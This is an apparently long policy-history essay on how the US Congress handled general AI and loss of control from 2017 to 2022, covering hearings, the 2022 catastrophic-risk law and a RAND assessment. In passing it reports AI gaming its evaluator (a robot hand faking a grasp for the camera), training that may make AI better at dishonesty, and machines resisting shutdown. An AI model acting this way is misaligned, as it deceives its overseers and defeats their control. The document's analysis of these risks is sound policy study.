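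Foster asked whether anyone on the panel thought Congress had enough technological capacity to deal with issues like AI. As Persons began to speak, Weber interrupted and joked, "I can answer that." Foster called the lack of capacity a huge problem and blamed cuts to congressional staff and their pay. He wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it technical advice until losing its funding in the 1990s.

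Foster praised the GAO's work but pointed out that its experts had met a year earlier, so their opinions were already a little dated. This further weakened the estimate of "decades", because the forum took place before DeepMind unveiled the 2017 Go program and before OpenAI published its compute study. Foster also said he would ask the witnesses in writing for the best sources of information on how quickly AI was coming, but his only written questions in the printed record are about patents.

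Brockman's main request was for better measurement of AI progress, which could also have answered Foster's question. He had already asked the Senate for this in 2016. At the House hearing he raised it in his opening remarks and in replies to four members, arguing that governments could not prepare for general AI without knowing how fast the field was moving. He also thought that officials measuring AI in different countries would have a reason to talk to each other, which would help with later safety agreements.

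Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, was the only member to ask how this would work. He asked whether AI needed a new agency, and whether that agency should report to Congress or the administration. Brockman thought a new agency was unnecessary. He suggested that existing ones set up standard tests for robots and hold public competitions on problems they wanted solved, and cited a Pentagon competition on satellite images as a model.

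These would have been easy to start, but they would not have measured general AI. Winning a contest on satellite images shows only that a program can interpret satellite images. To track generality, an agency would have needed to test the same system on many unrelated tasks and record how much extra training each one took. Brockman also did not say who should receive the results, and McNerney then asked about the electric grid.

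Measuring AI from outside was also likely to get harder. In 2016, Brockman had told senators that the biggest risk was losing the field's openness. At the 2018 hearing, he told Debbie Lesko, an Arizona Republican, that developers still shared most of their research but had to start thinking about what was too powerful to publish. He told Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, that universities were struggling to compete, because OpenAI's latest experiment had needed around 10,000 machines. If the leading research moved into companies that published less, the government would need its own access to their systems.

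Brockman was encouraged that members were considering a role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The committee was due to mark up a bill on NIST the next day. Comstock and Smith said the bill directed NIST to support AI development, but neither mentioned measuring progress towards general AI.

Congress came closest to granting the request with the 2020 law that told a national advisory committee to make recommendations on progress towards AGI. Under the U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the members advise the president and a White House office, and the government pays their travel expenses but no salary. The section does not provide for tests or require companies to share information.

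It is unclear how much the committee did with this duty. Its charter repeats the wording about AGI, according to *National AI Advisory Committee (US)*, a page from CAIDP, a group that follows AI policy. NIST's summary of the committee's work does not mention AGI. The law required a report by January 2022, but the committee's report on its first year did not appear until spring 2023. That report (NAIAC, 2023) did not include progress towards general AI among its four areas of focus, which were trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, and international cooperation.

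Later in 2023, the committee recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents involving AI, according to a list in NAIAC (2025). Such a system would help the government learn from failures only after they happened, whereas Brockman had wanted forecasts of what AI would be able to do. In November 2023, the Commerce Department announced an institute within NIST to test advanced models, more than five years after he had asked the House to start measuring and a year after ChatGPT's release.

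## What members asked and did not ask in other hearings, 2017 to 2022

The June 2018 hearing had general AI on its agenda. At two other Senate hearings on AI, members had to raise the subject themselves, and few did. Eleven senators questioned witnesses at a Commerce subcommittee hearing on December 12, 2017, and two mentioned general AI. Jerry Moran, a Republican from Kansas, asked whether it was science fiction, and Ted Cruz again asked when Skynet would go online. At an Armed Services subcommittee hearing on May 3, 2022, five senators spoke, and none mentioned general AI, superhuman AI or loss of control.

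Two hearings are too few to show how rare such remarks were across Congress. The count leaves out floor speeches and many other hearings, including those of the House Science Committee in June 2019 and September 2022, those of the House Financial Services Committee's AI task force, and a Senate Armed Services hearing in March 2018 at which Cruz asked questions. It also omits the hearing with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security* (2021). For the December 2017 hearing, the count includes the spoken questions and the written questions to three of the five witnesses. It omits the written questions to the other two, who were the ones who discussed general AI.

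News reports can't fill these gaps. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, reported that Pentagon witnesses at a March 2019 hearing stressed AI's value to defense and the need to compete with China and Russia. An article like that could easily omit a senator's passing question about general AI.

The table lists the two mentions and the remarks that came closest to one. The July 2017 exchange comes from press accounts. The other quotations from 2017 and 2022 come from two official transcripts, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019) and the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022).

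| Date and committee | Member | What the member asked or said | Witness's answer | Mention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 18, 2017, Senate Armed Services | Peters (D) | Asked about a rule on human operators and autonomous weapons | Selva warned of robots "we don't know how to control" | No |
| December 12, 2017, Senate Commerce | Moran (R) | Was general AI "more of a James Bond movie"? | Felten: today, yes; it is "not close" | Yes, a serious question that invited a dismissal |
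| Same hearing | Young (R) | Which ideas about AI and jobs were "a bit alarmist"? | Gil: general AI is "decades away at best" | No |
| Same hearing | Wicker (R) | Could AI launch a cyberattack without a human decision? | Gil: "That is possible" | No |
| Same hearing | Cruz (R) | How worrying was "the prospect of general AI", and when would Skynet go online? | Felten: "Hopefully never"; Gil: "we just don't know" | Yes, a serious question followed by a joke |
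| May 3, 2022, Senate Armed Services | Kelly (D) | How far off was AI that writes powerful attack code? | Horvitz: code-writing systems are "surprisingly real" | No |
| Same hearing | Rounds (R) | AI was not "10 years away" but already here | None | No |

### Moran and the James Bond movie

Moran, who had little time, asked the witnesses at the Commerce hearing which research agencies deserved money, whether science education was enough and who led research on farming. His fourth question was for Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had written that there was no clear technical path to general AI. Moran asked whether this meant that general AI was science fiction, "more of a James Bond movie than where we are today".

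Felten agreed that this was the case today. He said nobody could rule out general AI "far in the future" and people should stay alert to the possibility, but policy should focus on narrow AI, the kind that existed. Moran thanked the panel. Victoria Espinel, who led a trade group for software companies, then told him that software jobs in Kansas had grown by more than 30 percent.

Moran's question was sincere, but it was about the present, when general AI did not exist. Felten's answer was more useful because it included some advice. The obvious follow-up was to ask who should stay alert and what they should look for.

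Moran was unusually well placed to act on the answer. He had begun by pointing out that several members of the Commerce Committee also sat on the Appropriations Committee, whose reports on spending bills influence what agencies do. The Appropriations Committee could have used a sentence in one of those reports to ask the National Science Foundation to track progress towards general AI, at almost no cost.

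### Cruz asks about Skynet again

Later in the hearing, Cruz recalled a hearing he had chaired a year earlier, then asked what was holding back AI and its benefits. The answers included a lack of public understanding, a shortage of skills and regulators unprepared for the technology. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wanted "fewer cops and more sandboxes", meaning more room for companies to experiment.

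Cruz then said that general AI had generated fears, and named Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk among those who had raised concerns. He quoted Hawking's prediction that AI would "redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate" and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He also repeated Musk's line about summoning the demon. He asked, "How concerned should we be about the prospect of general AI?" He then rephrased the question, "in a nod to Terminator", asking when Skynet would go online.

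People laughed. "Hopefully never," said Felten, and Cruz told him that was the right answer.

Felten then answered seriously. He said technical experts disagreed about how likely such scenarios were, but virtually all of them thought general AI was far off, and the people most involved in AI research tended to be the most skeptical. He called the existing risks of AI "baby versions" of those that general AI would bring. He therefore thought policies that made sense for the present were also the right way to "warm up" for general AI, so the distant possibility mattered less to his choice of policies.

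Dario Gil, a vice president of research at IBM, agreed. He said everybody in the field would put general AI at least 20 years away, but that this is scientists' code for "we just don't know". He supported university projects that monitored progress, but thought it would be a mistake to base current policy on a hypothetical that researchers had no credible path to. Cruz thanked them, and his turn ended.

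This was a better question than the one Cruz asked in 2016. He named general AI, and Hawking's prediction included a specific mechanism the witnesses could discuss, the intelligence explosion. They talked about dates and policy, but did not say whether AI was already helping to design AI or what might slow the process down. Cruz had ended with Skynet, which made it easy for them to avoid the mechanism.

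The dates were also less certain than they sounded. Earlier in the hearing, Gil had told another senator that general AI was "decades away at best", which rules out the early arrival that "we just don't know" leaves open. The lack of a credible path was some evidence that general AI was far off, but recent progress in image recognition had shown how fast a field could change. Researchers in the survey that the White House cited in 2016 also agreed less about the date than Felten suggested.

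Felten's policy argument was stronger and resembled the White House's. But it works only if somebody solves the present problems, and people at the hearing disagreed about how to do that. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the government should not buy or use AI systems it could not explain. Espinel opposed any rule that would make companies give their algorithms or source code to a government agency. By Felten's reasoning, this dispute was partly about how to prepare for general AI, but no senator made the connection.

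Fixing smaller versions of the problem, such as an unfair loan program, does not fully prepare anyone for the kind of system Hawking and Bostrom worried about. A bank can switch off its loan program and use people instead, but they worried about a system that people could not switch off.

### The sponsors' silence

The hearing took place on the day Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey introduced their bill defining artificial general intelligence. All three asked questions, but none mentioned it.

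Young came closest when he asked which assumptions about AI and the labor market overstated the forces at work, and perhaps seemed alarmist, and which understated them. Gil answered with his estimate of "decades away at best" and said that discussions of jobs sounded alarmist when people framed them around general AI. Castro criticized a well-known Oxford study, which he said had predicted that 47 percent of American jobs would disappear. He noted that it predicted AI would replace fashion models and barbers. Neither named anything that people were underestimating, and Young did not repeat that half of his question.

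Young then told the witnesses about the advisory committee that he and Cantwell wanted to create, and asked what it should study. He did not say that the bill would require the committee to advise on general AI. He had just heard an IBM executive associate the subject with alarmism, so he may have preferred not to bring it up. He is just as likely to have thought of the committee mainly as a way to study jobs and economic growth, which he discussed at more length.

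Cantwell asked how AI could find faults in software before attackers did. Markey asked mostly about internet regulation and children's privacy. He also wondered whether children would develop less empathy if toys replaced people with computers that "cannot fully understand emotion as humans do". He did not mention his own bill, even though its definition of general AI included matching people in emotional behavior.

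Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, said people in the field had told him that self-driving cars might be AI's moonshot, and that once AI could steer a car through a complex city, it would transform every industry. He called this a key barometer, but it would be a poor one for general AI, because a system can learn to drive a car without learning to do anything else.

### Machines that act without a human decision

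Five months earlier, on July 18, 2017, the Senate Armed Services Committee considered whether General Paul Selva should serve another term as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the American military. According to WTVR's *US general warns of out of control killer robots* (2017), Peters asked about a Pentagon directive that kept a human operator involved in decisions to kill with autonomous weapons. He said the restriction would expire later that year.

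Selva replied that it was not reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life. He urged officials to defend the ethical rules of war, or they might release robots "that we don't know how to control". He conceded that this was "way off in the future", but said it needed attention now, according to Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva US Must Not Let Robots Decide Who Dies Supports LRSO* (2017). Selva had earlier coined the term "Terminator Conundrum" for the issue.

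This was a direct warning about loss of control from a very senior officer, but Selva raised the issue himself. Peters had asked who makes the decision to kill, which is a separate question because a weapon can choose its own targets and still obey an order to stop. Readers can check whether any senator pursued the warning in the official transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva* (2017).

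Selva's position was also more complicated than the headlines suggested. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's former head of acquisition, had publicly doubted that humans must always be involved in such decisions, and Selva told the committee that Kendall's argument was "very compelling".

At the December Commerce hearing, the chairman, Roger Wicker, a Republican from Mississippi, asked Gil a similar question about cyberattacks, whether a hostile force could let AI launch one with no person on its side deciding "to pull the trigger". In his opening statement, he had listed human control and oversight among the issues to address, along with privacy and jobs.

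Gil first said that humans would design such attacks. Wicker pressed him on whether the system itself might choose the day, and Gil said that was possible. Wicker asked how close this was. Gil did not give a date. He said defenders can work out the rules of an attack that follows a fixed program, whereas an attack based on machine learning could alter itself to suit its surroundings. He concluded that only AI could defend against it.

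Felten said that computer viruses already spread on their own and do what they are programmed to do, so AI would only make them more sophisticated. Espinel thought the system would make a recommendation rather than a decision, since a person would have chosen in advance to accept its recommendations. Wicker replied, "We're really talking about what's coming at us," and called on the next senator.

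Felten's comparison was accurate but not very reassuring, because whoever writes a virus often can't call it back. Espinel's argument is weak in the case Gil had just described, because if an attack can change after its launch, the person who approved it has approved something they have not seen. Wicker's question still does not count as a mention, because he was asking about an attacker who wanted the attack to happen and did not ask whether the attacker could stop it.

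Schatz returned at the end of the hearing to ask who was setting policy on autonomous weapons while Congress did nothing, and whether it was defense contractors or individual procurement officers. Felten said the country needed a national policy on these weapons, decided at the highest levels.

Algorithms had promoted false news stories and unsuitable children's videos, which prompted Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, to ask more broadly in writing whether there should be guidelines on which tasks were "still too important or sensitive to turn over". Cindy Bethel, a roboticist at Mississippi State University, said humans might need to check decisions about safety and should stay involved when weapons make decisions that affect human lives. Espinel was reluctant to set any firm limits. Castro wrote that mistakes by AI systems were not a problem unless they went undetected. That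 is reasonable for a video filter, but it assumes that whoever detects a mistake can still correct it.

### The cyberspace hearing of May 2022

The Armed Services hearing took place seven months before ChatGPT's release. Two of the three witnesses, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore, by then at Google, had testified at Cruz's hearing in 2016. The third was Andrew Lohn, who studied AI and security at Georgetown University. Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the hearing, asked the witnesses to bring the subject "down to our level".

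The senators asked whether the United States was ahead of China, how to train more people and how to protect pipelines and power grids. These were sensible questions for a subcommittee on cybersecurity during Russia's war in Ukraine, but the witnesses also gave the senators several openings to ask about more general or less controllable AI.

Horvitz said AI was developing at a pace nobody could have predicted a few years earlier. Models kept getting bigger, he said, and their progress showed no sign of leveling off. Near the end, when Rounds asked how much AI depended on powerful hardware, Horvitz said the largest models were showing "interesting emergent properties", which is researchers' term for abilities that appear as a model grows, without specific training. These abilities were evidence that AI was becoming more general, and they weakened the White House's 2016 argument that every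 application needed its own methods. Lohn added that the models' growth was starting to look hard to sustain because it required so much computing. Rounds thanked them without asking what the new abilities were.

Moore described poker-playing programs that account for opponents learning from them. Such a program can't always make the most obvious move, he said, because "it actually has to conceal its activities". He told the senators not to ignore this kind of research. The program hides its plans from opponents because its designers want it to win, but a senator could have asked how its operators would know if it was hiding something from them, which was close to one of Bostrom's worries.

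Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, asked the most searching questions. He quoted a 2020 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that found machines could not yet find and fix software flaws as well as experienced people. Lohn, who had contributed to the study, said the technology was now somewhat closer to doing so. He recommended reviving a 2016 DARPA contest in which automated systems tried to hack each other while defending themselves. The winner had then competed against some of the world's best human teams and finished last, though it was ahead of some of them at times. Since then, China had held at least seven such contests and the United States none.

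Kelly then asked how far AI was from writing powerful attack code with little human input, so that someone could list the requirements and then "hit a button and the code is written". Horvitz described Microsoft's Copilot, a system based on a language model, which helped programmers and could also produce code for attacks. He said systems that write code on request were "surprisingly real these days".

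Kelly described a particular ability, writing code, and how little help the machine should need, so Horvitz could compare the description with a real product. The question was not about general AI, since a narrow system could write code and do nothing else. Cruz, by contrast, had twice asked about a fictional computer and received reassurance. A senator could have asked about general AI in the same way Kelly asked about code, for example by asking how far a system was from doing every task in a junior analyst's job from written instructions.

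Rounds said it was hard to convince other senators that AI was "not something that is 10 years away" but was already part of many things people did. He meant the narrow AI of 2022. In July 2025, he proposed a Pentagon committee on artificial general intelligence.

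## The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

On June 23, 2022, seven weeks after the cyberspace hearing, Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced a bill about dangers that could destroy civilization or end the human species. Peters, the Michigan Democrat who had asked General Selva about autonomous weapons in 2017, chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Portman, of Ohio, was its senior Republican. A version of their bill became law six months later as part of the annual defense act.

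The 2022 act covers AI only through a phrase about emerging technologies and never mentions it by name, whereas the 2003 nanotechnology law had named AI that exceeds human capacity.

### The definitions

Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A pandemic that killed a third of the world's people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild.

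The act gives six examples of threats: nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from the "use and development of emerging technologies".

That last phrase is broad enough to include loss of control over AI. A terrorist who used AI to design a virus would be an intentional threat, while a system that escaped its makers' control would be an accidental one. The word "development" covers a system that causes harm while a laboratory is still training or testing it. But an official could comply with the phrase by studying only engineered viruses.

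The definition of a threat loosened between June and December. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) covered only threats that could seriously harm or destroy civilization worldwide, or cause extinction. The final law includes threats that could cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". A cyberattack that shut down the American power grid would probably qualify, and narrow AI might be able to carry one out.

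### What the government had to do

Portman and Peters wanted the president to set up a committee of senior officials within 90 days to assess these risks and plan for them. The final law gives this work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) instead of a committee, and requires them to coordinate with other agencies. The table compares the main duties.

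| Duty | Bill, June 2022 | Law, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks over the next 30 years | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years |
| Review intelligence and early warning systems | Part of the assessment | Omitted |
| Report on whether the government could keep working | Within 180 days of the assessment | Omitted |
| Plan how to meet civilians' basic needs | Strategy within a year | Annexes to existing federal plans, no deadline |
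| Publish steps for carrying out the plan | Within 90 days of the strategy | Omitted |
| Test the plan in an exercise | Within a year of those steps | Within a year of adding the annex |
| Report to Congress on the exercise | Within a year of the exercise | Within a year of the exercise |

The missing deadline for the annexes weakened the second half of the law. Under the June text, a president who used all the time available would have had to send Congress the last report by about March 2026. The law sets no such date, because the exercise has to follow the annex and the U.S. Code gives no deadline for the annex. The law also gives the secretary no new authority, except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports.

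For AI, the more important loss was the review of early warning systems. Greg Brockman had twice asked Congress for better ways to measure AI progress, and this review could have shown that the government had few. The law also dropped the Director of National Intelligence from the June bill's list of officials to work with.

The act improved on the June bill by requiring the assessment to be repeated, but the ten-year interval suits some threats much better than others. The second assessment is due in December 2033. The risk from supervolcanoes will probably not have changed much by then, but AI can change a great deal in a decade. Ten years before the act became law, a neural network had only just won the ImageNet image-recognition contest.

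### What the sponsors said about AI

The sponsors were more explicit about AI than their bill was. The committee approved an amended version on August 3, 2022. Its press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, listed "AI systems gone awry" first among catastrophic events for which the government was not ready, ahead of new strains of disease, biotechnology accidents, supervolcanoes and solar flares. Portman spoke of "runaway uses of emerging technology like artificial intelligence". Peters said the country needed a plan for threats that were hard to foresee, but did not mention AI.

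"AI systems gone awry" is a borderline mention. It describes a catastrophic failure of the system itself, which is close to loss of control. But a system can go awry while its owner can still switch it off, and the release did not specify what sort of failure the senators meant. Portman's "runaway uses" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the technology escapes its users' control, or only that its use spreads too fast for anyone to regulate.

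The formal report from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), was narrower. It discusses AI in one sentence, which calls it a "potential emerging risk" if people abuse it. This doesn't cover AI that causes harm nobody intended. The report shows that Congress meant "emerging technologies" to include AI, but doesn't mention that the bill's sponsors had also worried about AI going wrong by itself.

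### Why this bill could pass

One reason Portman gave for the bill was that COVID-19 had shown there were "deadly risks over the horizon for which we are not prepared". Supporters outside Congress argued similarly. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, pointed to hurricanes, earthquakes, cyberattacks and pandemics in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*. Brad Sherman, by contrast, had never been able to point to a recent disaster of the kind he feared.

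The other reasons are inferences, since neither the committee in its report nor the sponsors in their statements explained why the bill succeeded. The most important was probably the bill's breadth. A senator who considered Skynet a joke could support it because of pandemics or nuclear war, without having a view on general AI. Sherman, by contrast, had asked the House Science Committee to agree that machines with human abilities deserved a study of their own, and lost by two votes.

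The bill also benefited from its sponsors' positions, since Peters and Portman led the two parties on their committee, whereas Boehlert had opposed Sherman's amendment as chairman. The committee approved the bill by voice vote after Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, offered a substitute text that federal agencies had helped draft. Three days later, John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, joined as a cosponsor, as did Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who had asked in 2017 which tasks were too important to hand over to machines.

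In an estimate printed in the committee's report, the Congressional Budget Office found that the bill would impose no mandates on companies or states and would have almost no effect on revenues. The office did not estimate how much agencies would spend to carry it out. Because the bill imposed no mandates on them, AI companies had little reason to lobby against it, whereas the computer industry had opposed Sherman's proposal.

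But the bill still needed the defense act to become law. By October 11, it was part of a much larger text printed in the Congressional Record (2022). The separate Senate bill was placed on the Senate calendar on December 13 and went no further, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, which also lists an identical House bill that went to a subcommittee. The defense act became law on December 23. Support from both parties would probably not have been enough on its own, since the FUTURE bills also had sponsors from both parties and never passed.

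The law's breadth also had a drawback. Because it did not name AI, no senator had to defend the idea that AI might threaten civilization, and no agency had to treat AI as a separate subject. In March 2023, JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues welcomed the act in *Global catastrophic risks law approved in the United States* as the first time a nation had undertaken a detailed analysis of such risks. The people who wrote that analysis would decide how much of it concerned AI.

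### Portman's account in December 2023

Portman founded the Senate AI Caucus in 2019 with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and was its first Republican co-chair. He left the Senate soon after the act became law. On December 6, 2023, he sent a statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of Senate meetings on AI policy.

Portman (2023), in *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*, proposed an "AI policy cycle" in which the government would promote innovation, direct it towards productive uses such as health care and manufacturing, and reduce the harms of wider use without holding back the next round of innovation. He opposed a "Food and Drug Administration for algorithms", meaning a single regulator for all AI, because AI has too many uses for one approach. He wanted anyone proposing new powers to show first that existing ones were inadequate.

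The harms he discussed most were faked videos and the theft of American research by rivals such as China. He came closest to his 2022 concerns when he listed possible new measures, including "structures to monitor and manage novel risks from the most advanced AI systems", but he did not say what those risks were. The statement does not mention general AI, extinction, runaway systems or the 2022 act, although the act's first assessment was due 17 days later.

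The forum that day was about national security, so he had reason to concentrate on China and the military. But a system its operators could not stop would also be a national security problem, and he had already sponsored a law that covered it. His preference for dealing with AI one use at a time also has the same weakness as Tim Persons's similar advice in 2018, because the danger from a general system might come from abilities that all its uses share.

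Portman offered some support for the view that the defense act was decisive. He wrote that many of the AI Caucus's successful proposals had become law through the yearly defense acts, and took this as a sign of how closely AI and national security were connected. It may also reflect the fact that Congress reliably passes the defense act.

### What RAND concluded about AI

The deadline of December 23, 2023, passed without a published assessment. The Department of Homeland Security had given the work to a research center that RAND runs for it, and RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a newsletter dated October 31, announced the result about ten months late.

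*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed unclassified research on the six threats. The researchers took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. AI got its own chapter because of these choices, not because of anything in the law.

They argued that AI, unlike the other five threats, such as an asteroid impact, has no physical effect of its own but makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". It might falsely warn a commander of a nuclear attack, who then orders retaliation. It might also help someone design a pathogen, though they noted that the person would still need the equipment and skill to make it.

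AI can do this in two ways. A malicious person can use it, or the system can pursue something other than what its designers wanted. As an example of the second, Willis and colleagues described a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by rewarding it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grab the ball. This is the same kind of failure as the boat that Brockman described to Neal Dunn, but the robot's behavior deceived the person judging it. Willis and colleagues also cited research suggesting that attempts to train AI to be honest might make it better at dishonesty, and that retraining can hide an error instead of correcting it.

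Later in the chapter, Willis and colleagues considered whether AI might take control from humanity. They called the likelihood over a century unknowable and found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur in the next 30 years". They also wrote that it was unclear how losing control of a highly capable system would lead to a catastrophe, and described such scenarios as thought exercises.

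This was the most direct answer that any assessment ordered by Congress had given to the question Barbara Comstock raised in 2018, but its reasoning is weak. A lack of compelling evidence that something could happen does not show that it couldn't. The researchers cited two works for the 30-year claim, one about AI consciousness and one about whether language models' emergent abilities are a mirage. By Bostrom's argument, a machine could resist being switched off without being conscious. The second work is more relevant because it bears on how suddenly abilities might appear, but even gradual progress could add up to large advances in 30 years.

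The rest of the chapter also suggests how a catastrophe might follow. If AI could help a malicious person attack a power grid or design a pathogen, a system that had escaped control might be able to do some of the same things, with human help if necessary, as Sherman had argued.

They also did not reconcile their conclusion with the expert surveys they cited. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. In another study, 80 participants estimated a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The assessment's annual figure for a supervolcanic eruption implies a chance of about 0.2 percent over 30 years, one twenty-fifth of the AI estimate. The comparison is rough because the volcano figure is based on geological records and the AI figure on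 opinions. Only 32 of the 80 participants had expertise in AI, and many had studied existential risk, which may have made them more worried than other experts.

Willis and colleagues were more cautious in their overall judgment. They called the likelihood of a catastrophe involving AI "deeply uncertain", meaning that experts could not agree on how to model the problem or on the probabilities. In one table they list AI risk as increasing over the next decade, but in the text they write that the uncertainty makes any change hard to determine with confidence.

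Their options for reducing the danger included human oversight of AI decisions in high-risk areas, the ability to modify or roll back systems, and a pause in AI development until safety protocols were in place. They offered no options for recovering from an AI catastrophe because they thought the forms it might take were too uncertain. They therefore did not connect AI to the second half of the act, which is about getting food, water and shelter to survivors. Those plans would help after a long power failure, whatever its cause, but would not help anyone regain control of an AI system.

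### Since the assessment

*Global Existential Risks* (Pielke 2024) describes the assessment as the department's own publication. But RAND states in a disclaimer that the results do not necessarily reflect official department opinion, so the chapter on AI is better evidence of what the researchers believed than of what the government believed.

RAND recommended a federal research program to reduce the uncertainty, and plans for each threat once there was adequate evidence. Following that advice would delay detailed plans for AI, since the researchers had found little evidence to base them on. They also recommended adapting plans to uncertainties that research could not resolve. That is probably the better advice for AI, because an agency can test its ability to shut down a system without knowing how likely it is to need to.

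The OECD's *Country case study* suggests why follow-up might be slow. It found that the Department of Homeland Security had no office responsible for assessing risk across all the bodies involved in homeland security. An official said leaders might be reluctant to take on new risks without more resources, because they could be blamed for failure. The department had a program on emerging technologies, but its two main AI topics, adversaries' use of AI and fake content, both concerned misuse.

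It is unclear whether the department has written the annexes the act requires. The one-year deadline for the exercise starts only when the department adds an annex.

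## Why the remarks led to so little

Before ChatGPT, a member of Congress who raised general AI, superhuman AI or loss of control usually got an answer, but no further action followed. The table compares the main cases. Its last column covers only those three subjects, so it leaves out later bills on AI research or jobs.

| Speaker and date | Form | Framing | Answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
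| Sherman, April 2003 | Question at a hearing | Long argument, then a request for dates | 25 to 45 years; one witness hoped never | Clause in the 2003 nanotechnology law |
| Sherman, 2004 and 2005 | Committee amendments | Argument | Chairman: the experts agreed it was not pressing | Withdrawn in 2004; defeated 17 to 19 in 2005 |
| Cruz, November 2016 | Question from the chair | Question, then a joke | Nothing like Skynet was close; 10 to 100 years | None known |
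| Cantwell, Young, Delaney and others, December 2017 | Bill | Definition | No witness | Bill died; a 2020 law asked for advice on progress towards AGI |
| Moran, December 2017 | Question | Question that invited a dismissal | "Not close" | None known |
| Cruz, December 2017 | Question | Hawking's argument, then a joke | Far off, but "we just don't know" | None known |
| Comstock, June 2018 | Opening statement | Question she never put to the witnesses | None | Her written questions, which left out control |
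| Lipinski, June 2018 | Question | Question about a disagreement | Brockman: possibly soon; Persons: skeptical | None known |
| Weber, June 2018 | Question | Question about a definition | The field had not agreed on one | Turned to jobs |
| Esty, June 2018 | Remark before a question | Statement of concern | Li supported centers for AI ethics | None known |
| Dunn, June 2018 | Written questions | Alarm about "psychopath" AIs | Brockman's boat-racing example | None known before 2025 |
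| Portman and Peters, 2022 | Bill and press release | AI as one danger among several | No witness | Law in December 2022; assessment in 2024 |

In three of the twelve cases, something on the subject became law, although the 2020 clause may have had a different author from the 2017 bill. Members had written legislative text in all three. This is partly a truism, because a question can't become law, but a member who asks one can write legislation afterwards. Sherman questioned his experts in April 2003 and had an amendment in the bill within weeks. Cruz chaired his own hearing in 2016 but did not pursue the subject further.

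### Distant forecasts and science fiction

The best evidence that forecasts placing such AI far in the future mattered comes from Sherwood Boehlert, who told the committee in 2005 that he might have fought for Sherman's language if the problem were pressing. Moran's exchange also fits, since he thanked the panel and stopped after hearing that general AI was not close.

But members did little in response to short forecasts either. In 2018, Brockman told them that nobody could rule out general AI within five years, and this had no more effect than Felten's reassurance had on Moran. Persons contradicted Brockman at the same hearing, and members may have discounted a warning from someone who was trying to build the technology. Still, if members had done little mainly because general AI seemed far off, his warning should have prompted at least a request for more information.

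Science fiction made the subject easy to drop in both of Cruz's exchanges, and the jokes probably made the answers worse. But nothing came of Lipinski's serious question either, and Sherman lost by only two votes even though he talked about HAL and Data in committee.

### Nearer concerns and China

Members had five minutes each, and their constituents cared more about jobs and privacy than about general or superhuman AI, which nobody had built. In 2018, Weber went from the definition of general AI to jobs and American dominance in a single turn to speak.

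Lack of time explains less than it seems to. Written questions have no time limit, but Comstock's did not mention loss of control, which she had raised in her opening statement.

Rivalry with China does not explain the earliest failure well. Sherman's opponents in 2005 relied mainly on the experts, the computer industry and the Bush administration. Rohrabacher mentioned the country's competitiveness only in passing, when he said the money would do more for it elsewhere. By 2018 competition was a standard topic, and Brockman's warning that an arms race could make general AI less safe appeared only in his written testimony.

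### Committees, departures and technical advice

No committee was responsible for general AI. The science and commerce committees dealt with research and standards, the armed services committees with weapons, and the homeland security committees with disasters. Judy Biggert invoked these boundaries in response to Sherman in 2005, when he cited DARPA's plans.

The 2016 and 2018 hearings count against this explanation, because both panels dealt with the government's standards institute, NIST, and could have asked it for the measurements Brockman wanted. Having no one in charge of the issue would have been a bigger problem for a large measure, such as a licensing law, but nobody was proposing one.

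Several interested members left Congress for reasons unrelated to AI. Comstock lost her seat to Jennifer Wexton, a Democrat, in November 2018, less than five months after the hearing. Rohrabacher, who had mostly been a skeptic, lost his to Harley Rouda in the same election. Both left office in January 2019. So did Esty, who had announced in April 2018 that she would not run again, after criticism of how she had handled allegations of abuse against her former chief of staff. Lipinski lost the Democratic primary to Marie Newman in March 2020 and left the following January.

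Departures from Congress explain little beyond why nobody from that hearing's leadership returned to the subject in the next few years. Esty was already leaving when she spoke, but Lipinski had two and a half more years in the House, most of them in the majority. Weber, Sherman, Cruz, Moran, Cantwell, Young and Markey all stayed, and Cruz later chaired the full Senate Commerce Committee.

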